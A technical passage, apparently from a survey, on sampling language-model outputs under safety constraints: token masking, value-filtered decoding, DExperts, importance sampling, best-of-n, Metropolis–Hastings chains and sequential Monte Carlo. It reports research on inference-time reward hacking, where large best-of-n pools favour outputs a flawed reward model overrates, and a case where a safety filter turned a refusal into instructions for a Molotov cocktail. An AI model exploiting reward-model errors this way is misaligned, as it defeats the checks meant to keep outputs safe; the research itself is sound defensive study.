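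The distortion is known for each sample because the program already computes every local normaliser. Sequential Monte Carlo uses these normalisers as weights to correct the samples.

### Estimated prefix values

Local reweighting is exact when the token factors are the correct prefix values. With estimated values, each output's weight is off by a product of ratios, up to a constant that all outputs share. Each prefix of the output contributes one ratio, which is its estimated value divided by the average estimate after one more token. Correct values make every ratio 1. Masking is equivalent to estimating a prefix's value as 1 if it has a valid completion and 0 if it doesn't.

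Suppose a classifier estimates the prefix value after A as 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1, and correctly estimates the value after B as 0.8. The first token is then A with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.08) = 77%. This is closer to the target than masking is, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats instead of 0.32, but the odds of "A, safe" are still three times what they should be.

Nie and colleagues bound how far inaccurate estimates can shift the token distribution at a single step. If no estimate is off by more than δ, and the average prefix value of the allowed tokens under masking is m, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is at most δ/(m − δ), provided δ is smaller than m. With errors of up to 0.05 and an average of 0.9, the distance is at most 0.06. In the toy case, m is 0.17 and the error is 0.2, so the bound doesn't apply. Estimates therefore have to be most accurate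 on prompts where the base model is rarely safe.

Nie and colleagues tried a low-compute estimate that looks one token ahead by adding up the probabilities of the valid next tokens. In a test on brackets, it lowered the total variation from 0.418 to 0.359, while exact values lowered it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the estimate increased the error.

### The exponential rule

Many safety methods use a different token factor, exp(λ × estimated V), where V is the probability that the finished output will be safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them, including controlled decoding. This factor resembles the one in the soft target p(y|x)exp(λ × reward), with λ = 1/β, but does not produce that target exactly. The correct token factor is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the possible continuations, which generally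 differs from the exponential of the average reward. If the reward is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, the correct factor is 1 + V × (e^λ − 1).

In the toy case with λ = 2, the first token should be A with probability 70.7%, and the exponential rule gives 68.9%. With λ = 10, the correct probability is 53.0%, but the rule gives 0.8%. As λ grows, the rule's probability of choosing the highest-value token approaches 1, while the soft target approaches the hard one.

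With a λ that depends on the step, the rule also gives exactly the next-token distribution closest to the base model among all those whose average value is at least some level c. Einbinder and colleagues prove that meeting this condition at every step makes the finished outputs safe with probability at least c. But the condition is stricter than requiring c for finished outputs alone, so the rule may move farther from the base model than it needs to.

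### Experts and anti-experts

An older method, introduced in *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), needs no estimate of how the output will end. It uses two small language models, an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. Each token's factor is the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a power that sets the strength. To keep the text fluent, the method considers only tokens to which the base model gives a reasonably high probability.

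The DExperts paper tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, 25 continuations per prompt, and a strength of 2. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of prompts with the base model and 12.8% with DExperts. The best earlier method tested, GeDi, reached 21.7%. Perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 25 to 32 under DExperts and to 60 under GeDi. Human raters also found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 and equally fluent.

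DExperts needs little training data, and it uses only the base model's output probabilities. With an anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments and an expert trained on a similar amount of non-toxic text, it roughly matched GeDi. DExperts also lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on a version of GPT-3 available only through an online interface.

None of these tests measured the distance to a target, and the toy case shows why that matters. If the expert writes exactly like the base model's safe outputs and the anti-expert exactly like its unsafe ones, the token factor at strength 1 is the change in the odds of a safe ending, whereas the exact rule uses the change in its probability. "A, safe" gets 20% instead of 52.9%, and at strength 2 it gets 0.7%. With perfect experts, the method avoids openings that often end badly even when a safe ending is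 available, which is the opposite error from masking.

### Evidence from program code

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives a real example of the masking error. A code model has to complete a call to the function that computes the rank of a matrix. It assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a name the current version of the library no longer has, 19.21% to the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

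The mask can't remove the opening `matrix`, because other valid names start with it. Once the model has written `matrix_`, it gives 99.59% of the probability to `rank`, which the mask forbids, and renormalising scales the remaining 0.41% up to 100%. `matrix_power` ends up with 57.70% and the correct name with 20.12%. Under the target, the correct name would be about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

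Their method, also called AdapTrack, goes back and changes earlier tokens:

1. Start by assuming that every prefix not yet examined has a value of 1.
2. After drawing a token, check which next tokens are valid, and lower the estimated values of the current prefix and all earlier ones accordingly.
3. Recompute the probability of each token already written. Keep the token with probability new/old, and otherwise replace it with a different one.

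In the example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. In the toy case, when a run opens with A, only 10% of what follows turns out to be valid. The probability of A therefore falls from 90% to 0.09/0.19 = 47.4%, and the run switches to B about half the time. Across all the paths a run can take, the total probability of "A, safe" is 52.9%, exactly the target.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, had moved to longer names. The mask used information about the version that the model did not have. With the new names, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B was right 7.2% of the time without a mask, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files from GitHub, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%.

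The gains on ordinary programming tasks were smaller. On HumanEval, with a mask that enforces correct types, the same model rose from 64.2% under masking to 69.2%, and StarCoder2 7B rose only from 37.1% to 37.7%. All these scores use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so they show how masking changes the top choice but not the whole distribution.

A separate test measured each method's average KL divergence from the base model, using 2,000 samples per problem for most problems. The divergence was 11.46 nats under masking and 9.97 under AdapTrack. Both figures include the same unknown −ln Z, so AdapTrack came about 1.5 nats closer to the target. The two methods were almost equal on one of the four datasets.

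With the old function names, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking did, and with the new names about 60% more often. These outputs were only about 5 to 14 tokens long. A long output with a tiny Z could require far more backtracking. If the text is streamed, the program also can't take back what the user has already seen.

### When masking is not to blame

Structured output often makes models less accurate. Reddy and colleagues asked models to solve the problems in MATH-500 and return the solution as JSON. A 7-billion-parameter model got 71.4% right with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt described the format, and 43.6% when a mask also enforced it. Across six models, masking lowered accuracy by between 9 and 28 percentage points.

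They attribute this to the "projection tax", the sum of ln(1/z) over all steps. Its average over masked outputs is KL(masked‖base). In the toy case this is 2.09 nats, but the target is 1.77 nats from the base model, so only 0.32 nats of the tax is distortion. If every reply must open with a brace that the model would write once in a thousand times, that step adds 6.9 nats to the tax but no distortion, because correct sampling would add the same amount.

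The accuracy loss may therefore arise because masking samples badly from the valid outputs, or because the model reasons worse when it has to write JSON. The experiment can't separate these causes because it has no condition that samples from the target distribution, such as rejection sampling with the same prompt.

Their remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, lets the model write an unconstrained answer, adds it to the prompt, and then generates the JSON with a mask. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 43.6% to 52.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 1-billion-parameter model went from 15.2% to 39.0%. The extra pass added about 13% to the larger model's running time.

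The draft also raises the local normalisers. Their average for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.80 to 0.92, and across sampled drafts, the log of the local normalisers correlated with correct answers at 0.71. But of the six models, the two with the largest increases (0.36 and 0.17) gained the least accuracy, 6 points each. The model with the smallest increase (0.05) gained 11 points, so distortion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

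Adding a draft to the prompt changes the target distribution, which is useful when the old target was poor but doesn't make the sampling exact. The method samples drafts with the base model's probabilities, while exact sampling of draft and answer together would favour drafts likely to lead to a valid answer. The second stage also depends heavily on the draft. In four models, it kept 73% to 84% of correct drafts correct and repaired at most 3.3% of wrong ones. A safety system using this method would condition its answer on unfiltered text, so a harmful draft could make a harmful answer more likely.

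### Value-filtered decoding

The methods above either approximate the global target or miss it by accident. Einbinder and colleagues instead propose a local rule that aims to change the base model's output only when it is heading towards unsafe text. At each step, value-filtered decoding allows only tokens whose prefix value is at least a threshold c, and renormalises their base probabilities. This gives the next-token distribution closest to the base model's among those that use only the allowed tokens.

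The values come from a small network that reads the base model's internal activations and predicts whether the finished output will be safe. The program draws a token from the base model and keeps it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it keeps the token with the highest value.

With correct values, filtering never makes a prompt less safe, and from any point the filtered model can reach, the probability of a safe ending is at least c. If there is also at least one acceptable first token, every output is safe. This is because a finished output has a value of 1 or 0, so the filter removes every token that would complete an unsafe output. A prefix with value c or more always has at least one next token with value c or more, because its value is the average of theirs. Any unsafe output in practice comes from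 wrong estimates or from the fallback.

#### The limit on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's output would have been safe but the filter changes it, because the value dropped below c somewhere along the way. For a single prompt, the probability of this, given that the base output is safe, is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − Z(x))/Z(x)

where Z(x) is the probability that the base model answers safely. The proof compares how likely the text so far is among unsafe outputs and among safe ones. Averaged over the safe outputs, this ratio is 1 at every step, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then says that it ever reaches k with probability at most 1/k. The value falls below c exactly when the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × Z(x)/(1 − Z(x)).

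If the base model is safe 99% of the time and c is 0.5, the filter disturbs at most 1% of safe outputs. In the toy case with the same threshold, the formula gives a bound of 4.9, which is no limit because a fraction can't exceed 1, and the filter removes 52.9% of safe outputs. The bound is below 1 only when c is smaller than Z(x), so it is useful for ordinary prompts but not for dangerous ones.

The proof fails when the values are estimated, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c from data. They collect safe outputs from the base model, record the lowest estimated value in each, and choose c so that at most a fraction α of these minimums fall below it. The limit α then holds on average for new safe outputs, however poor the estimates are, as long as the new prompts resemble the old ones. It may not hold for an attacker's prompts, which will not resemble them. A poor estimator also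 lowers the threshold and reduces safety.

#### Robustness to wrong estimates

An error in an estimated value changes the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas every error affects the exponential rule. If estimates are off by at most η, the exponential rule's next-token distribution moves by at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation, and this limit can be reached. For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.10 when λ = 2 and 0.46 when λ = 10.

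In the toy case with c = 0.5, estimating A's value at 0.3 instead of 0.1 makes no difference, since the filter rejects A either way. With c = 0.2, the same error lets A through, and the probability of "A, safe" rises from zero to 90%. The filter is more robust to such errors when fewer tokens have values near the threshold.

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The filter produced more safe outputs in 14 of 15 settings, but its advantage was more in overall safety than in resistance to noise. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the strongest noise lowered the filter's share of safe outputs from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. Controlled decoding was also at its weakest setting, λ = 0.2, which was chosen to match the filter's estimated threshold.

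#### Results

The main experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of prompts. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the base model was safe 84% of the time. The filter, with 40 candidates per step, gave these results:

| Limit α on unnecessary interventions | Safe | Helpful | Output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
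| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The strict limit of 5% brought no measurable gain in safety. Raising the share of safe outputs from 84% to 93.5% meant changing more than half of all outputs, though only 16% were unsafe to begin with. The other methods changed every output, and the filter's outputs stayed closest to the base model's on all three datasets. The filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as that of the other methods, and sometimes better. The drop in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

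The safety figures depend on a single judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also labelled the value network's training data. It agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of 280 examples. Its errors are therefore about as common as the remaining unsafe outputs, and the value network may have learned the same errors.

The value network ranks outputs well but estimates probabilities poorly. Its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual safety rates, was between 0.13 and 0.20. The filter still works because it calibrates the threshold separately, but the exact next-token rule would not, because it multiplies by the values themselves. Einbinder and colleagues list cases where the filter made a safe output unsafe. In one, the base model declined a question about Molotov cocktails and suggested other topics. The filter replaced a word in the refusal, and the new sentence went on to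 describe the device.

### What the filter gives up

No threshold reproduces the target in the toy case. With c at or below 0.1, the filter allows both openings and gives "A, safe" 90%, the same as masking. With c between 0.1 and 0.8, it allows only B, so "A, safe" gets 0% and the result is 0.75 nats from the target. The filter can't produce the target's 52.9% because it either keeps a token's base odds or removes the token.

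The filter loses safe outputs that have risky openings. A reply about overdose symptoms might begin in a way that often leads to dangerous advice, and the filter would block that opening even when the reply would have turned out well. The target keeps such replies. Later weighting cannot restore them, because the sampler never produces them. Plain masking is easier to correct in this respect, since it leaves every allowed output possible.

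The experiments omit the strongest competitor, rejection sampling. With a perfect check, it never intervenes unnecessarily, and it samples from the target. If 84% of outputs were safe for every prompt, it would need only 1.2 tries on average. Unlike rejection sampling, the filter can act before the output is finished. This matters when a system shows its text to the user as it is written, or when safe outputs are so rare that redrawing is too slow. When safe outputs are that rare, though, the filter's limit on unnecessary interventions holds only for thresholds too low to steer the early tokens much.

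## Reweighting complete outputs

Local reweighting gives some complete outputs too much probability and others too little. A program can correct this by drawing several complete outputs and choosing among them with suitable probabilities. The safety factor then scores only complete outputs, so it can be any classifier or reward model, including one that can't score partial replies.

### Importance weights

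Let q(y|x) be the proposal, the distribution that the program actually draws from. It could be the base model, the base model with a mask, or a fine-tuned model. The importance weight of a draw is its unnormalised target probability divided by its proposal probability:

w(y) = p(y|x) φ(x,y) / q(y|x)

The expected weight of a draw is the sum of q(y|x) × w(y) over all outputs. The proposal probability cancels, which leaves the sum of p(y|x)φ(x,y), or Z(x). The average weight of n draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z(x), meaning that over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true value, even if n is small. This requires only that the proposal can produce every output the target allows.

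To get a sample, the program picks one of the n draws with probability proportional to its weight. This is self-normalised importance sampling, and it is biased because it divides each weight by the sum of the weights. That sum is n times the estimate of Z, and dividing by an unbiased estimate doesn't give an unbiased result. In the extreme case of n = 1, the program has to pick its only draw whatever the weight, so it samples from the proposal.

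In the two-token example with masking as the proposal, each weight is the product of the local normalisers. The weight is 0.1 for "A, safe", which is drawn 90% of the time, and 0.8 for "B, safe", which is drawn 10% of the time. The expected weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, which equals the target's normalising constant. The probability of returning "A, safe" is 90% with one draw, 83% with two, 63.3% with ten and 54.0% with a hundred, against 52.9% under the target. When the number of draws n is large, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

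If the base model is the proposal, the weight is just the safety factor. With a hard factor, the program picks at random among the safe draws, and as long as there is at least one, the pick follows the target exactly. But ten draws contain only 1.7 safe outputs on average, so most of the computation is wasted. All ten are unsafe 15.5% of the time. Every weight is then zero, and the system has to refuse or draw again.

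A soft factor hides this failure because its weights are never zero. At β = 0.1, the target distribution puts only 0.02% of its probability on unsafe outputs, but a program that draws ten outputs still returns an unsafe one at least 15.5% of the time. The chance that every draw is unsafe doesn't fall to 0.02% until the program makes 46 draws.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much a weighted set of draws is worth is the effective sample size:

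ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For base draws with a hard factor, it is the number of safe draws. In the toy case, a large set of masked draws has an effective sample size 40% of its actual size, compared with 17% for base draws, so masking makes a better proposal even though its distribution is wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the proposal matches the target, every weight equals Z. The effective sample size is then n.

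A high effective sample size does not prove that the draws are good, because it is calculated only from the outputs that were drawn. There is a 35% chance that ten masked draws all open with A. Their weights are then all 0.1 and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, even though "B, safe" is missing and the estimate of Z is 0.1 instead of 0.17. With long outputs, the largest weights may belong to text that the proposal almost never generates. Most estimates of Z will then be too low, and a few very high ones will raise the average.

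### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, tested it on the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 with 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and generated ten continuations per prompt. Best-of-n lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 37.25% to 2.75%. However, they used the same classifier to choose the outputs and to measure toxicity, so the test could not reveal the classifier's errors.

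They also steered the model towards toxic text, which is rare after a harmless prompt. Best-of-n produced toxic text for 37% of harmless prompts, compared with 88% for one of their methods, which estimates prefix values from the classifier's gradient. Choosing among finished outputs works poorly when the base model rarely writes text that scores highly.

#### The distribution it samples from

Let F(y) be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if no draw scores higher and at least one scores the same. If no two outputs have the same score, this gives the formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

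best-of-n(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

When each output has a small probability, best-of-n returns y with probability close to p(y|x) × n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of base outputs that score lower than y. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the base model by a factor that depends only on how the outputs rank. If the ranking stays the same, a reply that scores 1.01 has the same advantage over a reply that scores 1 as it would if it scored 100. The exponential target multiplies by exp(reward/β), so the size of the gap matters.

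The factor never exceeds n, so best-of-n makes any kind of harm at most n times as likely as under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. The exponential factor has no such limit unless the reward is bounded.

The formula also gives the divergence from the base model. Under best-of-n, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) is

ln n − (n−1)/n

Many papers had used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL(best-of-n‖base). Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If no output has a base probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is accurate for long, varied text and moderate n. It can be far off when many outputs tie. In the toy case, with a score of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe and ties broken at random, the true divergence for n = 10 is 1.09 nats, and the formula gives 1.40. For n = 100, the true divergence is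 1.77 and the formula gives 3.62. The true divergence can't exceed −ln Z = 1.77, because once the pool contains a safe output, further draws don't change the distribution of the selected output.

#### How it differs from the exponential target

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that if rewards are roughly normally distributed, best-of-n resembles an exponential target whose β shrinks as n grows. By the paper's formula, β is about 0.42 standard deviations of the reward at n = 100 and 0.27 at n = 10,000. Extra draws in best-of-n therefore change the target, unlike in importance sampling, where they bring the samples closer to a fixed one.

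Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward/β), instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. This is self-normalised importance sampling from the base model, so it approaches the exponential target as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes another variant, best-of-Poisson, which takes the highest-reward output but chooses the number of draws at random. If rewards are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, its divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential target with the same average reward, which is the minimum possible. Real rewards become uniform only after each score is converted to its rank, so best-of-Poisson approximates an exponential of the rank, not of the original reward.

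### When more draws make the answer worse

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one kind of bad reply, which the base model writes once in every thousand replies. Best-of-10 sampling returns it 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 more than 99% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the true reward of best-of-n sampling falls below that of a good alternative. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows as the square root of the product of n and the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows this way, so no sharper analysis can remove the second part in general.

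In the experiments, the small model Phi-3-Mini answered the GSM8K word problems with n = 8,192. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6% below that of a single draw. With reward models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, it rose by 12.1% and 13.1%. A large n can therefore help, but only if the reward model is accurate on the unusual outputs that a large pool contains.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a steeper fall. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The paper's remedy is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so subtracting its prediction error from the reward penalises them.

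With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%, and BigBench-Hard accuracy was 11.0%. Choosing by the penalty alone, without the reward, gave 80.3% and 22.1%. On BigBench-Hard, picking the most typical response worked better than any method that used the reward model. The penalty may improve safety less, because a harmful reply can be typical of the base model.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. A developer can therefore look for the best n by scoring a sample of outputs with a more trustworthy judge and stopping when the average score peaks. In one test they made the reward inaccurate only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned β gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

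Sampling correctly from the exponential target doesn't solve the problem either. If the bad reply above has a reward 1 higher than all others, it takes up 96% of the target probability at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues instead use the factor (reward − λ)/β, set to zero wherever it is negative. The constant λ, estimated from the draws, makes the probabilities sum to one. Because this factor grows linearly with the reward, rejection sampling needs on the order of R/β draws for rewards between 0 and R, whereas with the exponential factor it can need exp(R/β). For R/β = 10, that is tens of draws instead of 22,000. With the weak reward model and the best β, GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.9% instead of falling by 5.6%. With the two strongest reward models, the method did about as well as best-of-n.

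### Markov chains

A Markov chain method keeps one current output and repeatedly tries to replace it. From the current output y, the program proposes a new one, y′, with probability q(y′|y), and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(y′|x) φ(x,y′) q(y|y′)] / [p(y|x) φ(x,y) q(y′|y)])

If it rejects y′, it keeps y for another step. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Z cancels in the ratio. The rule ensures that a chain whose outputs already follow the target moves from y to y′ as often as from y′ to y, so its distribution stays the same. If the chain can also reach every allowed output and doesn't cycle, it converges to the target from any starting point.

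The simplest proposal is a fresh draw from the base model. The base probabilities then cancel too, and the program accepts with probability min(1, φ(x,y′)/φ(x,y)). *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) gives this rule for the random noise an image generator starts from. With a hard factor, the chain moves only when a fresh draw is safe (17% of the time in the toy case), so it takes as much work as rejection sampling.

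Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, keeps part of the current output. It picks a position at random, lets the base model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the result with probability

min(1, exp((reward(y′) − reward(y))/β) × length of y / length of y′)

The length ratio corrects for longer outputs having more positions to pick from. The formula contains no token probabilities, so the method also works with a model available only through an online interface, provided the interface can continue a given text.

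On an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, QAlign averaged 67.1% accuracy across five benchmarks with 1,024 samples per question, against 53.5% for best-of-n. But QAlign takes a majority vote over its chain's outputs, and a plain majority vote over samples from the base model already reached 62.3%. An importance-weighted vote, which has the same target as QAlign, reached 59.2%. Much of the gap between QAlign and the weighted vote comes from one instruction-following benchmark. On the other four, QAlign averaged about 65% and the weighted vote about 62%.

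Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals. This keeps the chain moving, but β also defines the target distribution. In a safety system, the builder has to set β based on the remaining risk, even if the chain then accepts few proposals.

#### Chains with a mask

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, combine the chain with masking. Their constraint is a grammar, and the algorithm works as follows:

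1. Generate a first valid output with the mask.
2. Pick a position in the current output and keep the text before it.
3. Generate the rest again with the mask.
4. Accept or reject the new output by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
5. After k rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the current output.

The paper compares three ways of picking the position. "Uniform" gives every position the same chance, "Priority" favours positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and "Restart" always starts from the beginning. Every output is valid whatever k is, so stopping early can make only the proportions wrong.

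Under Restart, the acceptance probability is min(1, w(y′)/w(y)), the ratio of the importance weights capped at 1. In the toy case, the chain always accepts a move from "A, safe" to "B, safe" and accepts the reverse with probability 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%. The probability of "A, safe" falls from 90% at the start to 64.2% after five rounds and 56.3% after ten. Importance sampling with the same eleven masked draws gives 62.4%.

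Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 36 problems that involved writing short formulas or parsing sentences. After ten rounds, the estimated KL divergence from the target was lower than under plain masking by an average factor of 2.1 for Uniform, 2.4 for Priority and 5.1 for Restart. The estimates use 100 runs per method and leave out valid outputs that never appeared in the experiments.

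A second test was fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to find bugs. The model wrote 100 starting inputs for the database engine SQLite, and a standard fuzzing tool varied them for an hour. Only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs were valid, so rejection sampling would need about 25,000 generations for 100 inputs, while a Restart chain with ten rounds needs 1,100.

| Method | SQLite code branches reached | XML parser branches reached |
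|---|---|---|
| Masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Restart, 10 rounds | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Uniform, 10 rounds | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Priority, 10 rounds | 33.7% | 12.8% |

All three chains beat masking, but the closer a chain came to the target by KL divergence, the fewer branches it reached. Restart came closest and reached the fewest. Fuzzing benefits from variety, so these results are only indirect evidence that the outputs have the right proportions. The experiments also cover only one language model and two programs.

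#### What convergence does not promise

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the total variation distance to the target never increases between rounds and tends to zero, as long as the chain sometimes restarts from the beginning. They do not prove how fast it converges. For Restart, a standard argument bounds the distance after k rounds by (1 − Z/W)ᵏ, where W is the largest importance weight. With a mask, W is at most 1, because no local normaliser exceeds 1. If Z is 0.004, as the SQLite test suggests, and W is close to 1, the bound is 0.96 after ten rounds and takes about 1,150 rounds to fall below 0.01. Rejection sampling, by comparison, gives an exact sample after 250 tries on average.

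The chain may converge much faster than this bound, but we can't confirm that from its output. If an allowed output has a large weight and the mask rarely generates it, a short chain will probably never visit it and will look stable anyway. Once the chain finds it, it may reject hundreds of proposals in a row and return the same text each time. Successive outputs also resemble each other, so a thousand rounds give less information than a thousand independent samples.

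### Choosing a method

For a hard factor, the choice depends mainly on Z and how many outputs the builder needs per prompt. The boundaries below are rough and depend on how long a user can wait.

| Z | Base draws per safe output | One output per prompt | Hundreds of outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Under 10 | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | Rejection sampling with a limit, then refusal | Masked draws with importance weights |
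| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 to 10,000 | Masked chain, or refusal | Masked draws with weights, or long chains |
| Below 0.0001 | Over 10,000 | Refusal | None of these methods is reliable |

A classifier that judges only finished replies can't provide a mask, so the chain needs a safe output from another source to start from. If that output comes from rejection sampling, it is already an exact sample, and a builder who needs only one can stop there. It is also a good starting point for generating hundreds, because every later output of the chain then follows the target exactly, and rewriting the end of a safe reply may succeed far more often than writing a new one. The remaining drawback is that the outputs resemble each other.

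For a soft factor with upper bound M, rejection sampling accepts a fraction Z/M of draws instead of Z. If the bound is unknown or very large, soft best-of-n or a chain like QAlign can replace rejection sampling, with an error that depends on the number of draws. Ordinary best-of-n suits a builder who wants one high-scoring answer and doesn't need a particular distribution. The builder should use a better judge than the reward model to choose n, and keep n small if no such judge exists.

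When Z is tiny, the program has to use information about partial outputs. Sampling from the exponential target takes time proportional to the length of the output if the program has exact prefix values, according to *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026).

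## Reweighting partial outputs with sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling and Markov chains score only complete outputs, so when Z is tiny, most of the computation goes into outputs that fail. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scores outputs while they are being generated. It extends many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones.

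Checking partial replies can save a lot of computation. Suppose a reply has ten sentences and each goes wrong half the time, so Z is about 0.001. Of 100 complete draws from the base model, usually none is safe. If we instead check 100 particles after every sentence, about 50 pass each time, and copies of them replace those that fail. About 50 safe replies remain after the last check.

### The algorithm

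To compare partial outputs, SMC uses a twist function ψ(s), which estimates the prefix value of a partial output s. It also needs a proposal q, which may be the base model, a masked model or something better. With N particles, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with N empty outputs, each with weight 1.
2. Extend every unfinished particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
3. Multiply each extended particle's weight by the incremental weight given below.
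4. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as N/3, resample: draw N particles from the current ones with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and give each copy the average weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every particle has ended, then return one with probability proportional to its weight.

For a particle s extended by the token v,

incremental weight = [p(v|x, s) / q(v|x, s)] × [ψ(s followed by v) / ψ(s)]

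The twist function is 1 for the empty output. When a token completes the output, the true safety factor φ(x,y) replaces ψ(s followed by v).

A step can also be longer than a token. Loula and colleagues extend Python programs a whole line at a time, because a half-written line can't be run.

### Why the estimate of Z stays unbiased

The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z(x), even if the twist function is badly wrong. This is because, for any partial output s, the total weight of the particles that hold it averages N × p(s|x) × ψ(s) over many runs.

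Extending the particles preserves this rule. A particle at s adds v with probability q(v|x, s), and the incremental weight divides by the same q and replaces ψ(s) with the value of ψ for the longer output. Resampling preserves the rule too. If all the weights sum to W, a particle with weight w gets Nw/W copies on average, each with weight W/N, so its expected total weight is still w. At the end, φ has replaced ψ, and the expected total weight for each complete output y is N × p(y|x) × φ(x,y). Summing over all outputs and dividing by N gives Z(x).

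The argument also works when the weights are random, as long as they are right on average. Loula and colleagues use this when testing every token against a grammar would be slow. They test a random subset of tokens and divide each token's score by its chance of being in the subset.

The twist function must be positive for every partial output that can still lead to an allowed output, because a particle with weight zero cannot be recovered. Suppose prefix values in the two-token example are estimated by finishing each partial output twice and taking the share of safe endings. Both endings are unsafe, giving an estimate of zero, 81% of the time after A and 4% of the time after B. If the program drops those particles, "A, safe" ends up with 18% instead of 52.9%, however many particles it uses. Adding a small constant to every estimate fixes this.

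Any twist function that meets this condition can be used. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that a better one reduces the variance of the weights "without changing the target".

### The toy case with 100 particles

Suppose the two-token example is run with 100 particles and the base model as the proposal. After the first token, on average, 90 particles hold A and 10 hold B. With the correct prefix values, each A particle has weight 0.1 and each B particle has weight 0.8. The totals are 9 and 8, so A has 9/17 = 52.9% of the weight, matching its probability under the target. Resampling then gives an average of about 53 A particles and 47 B particles.

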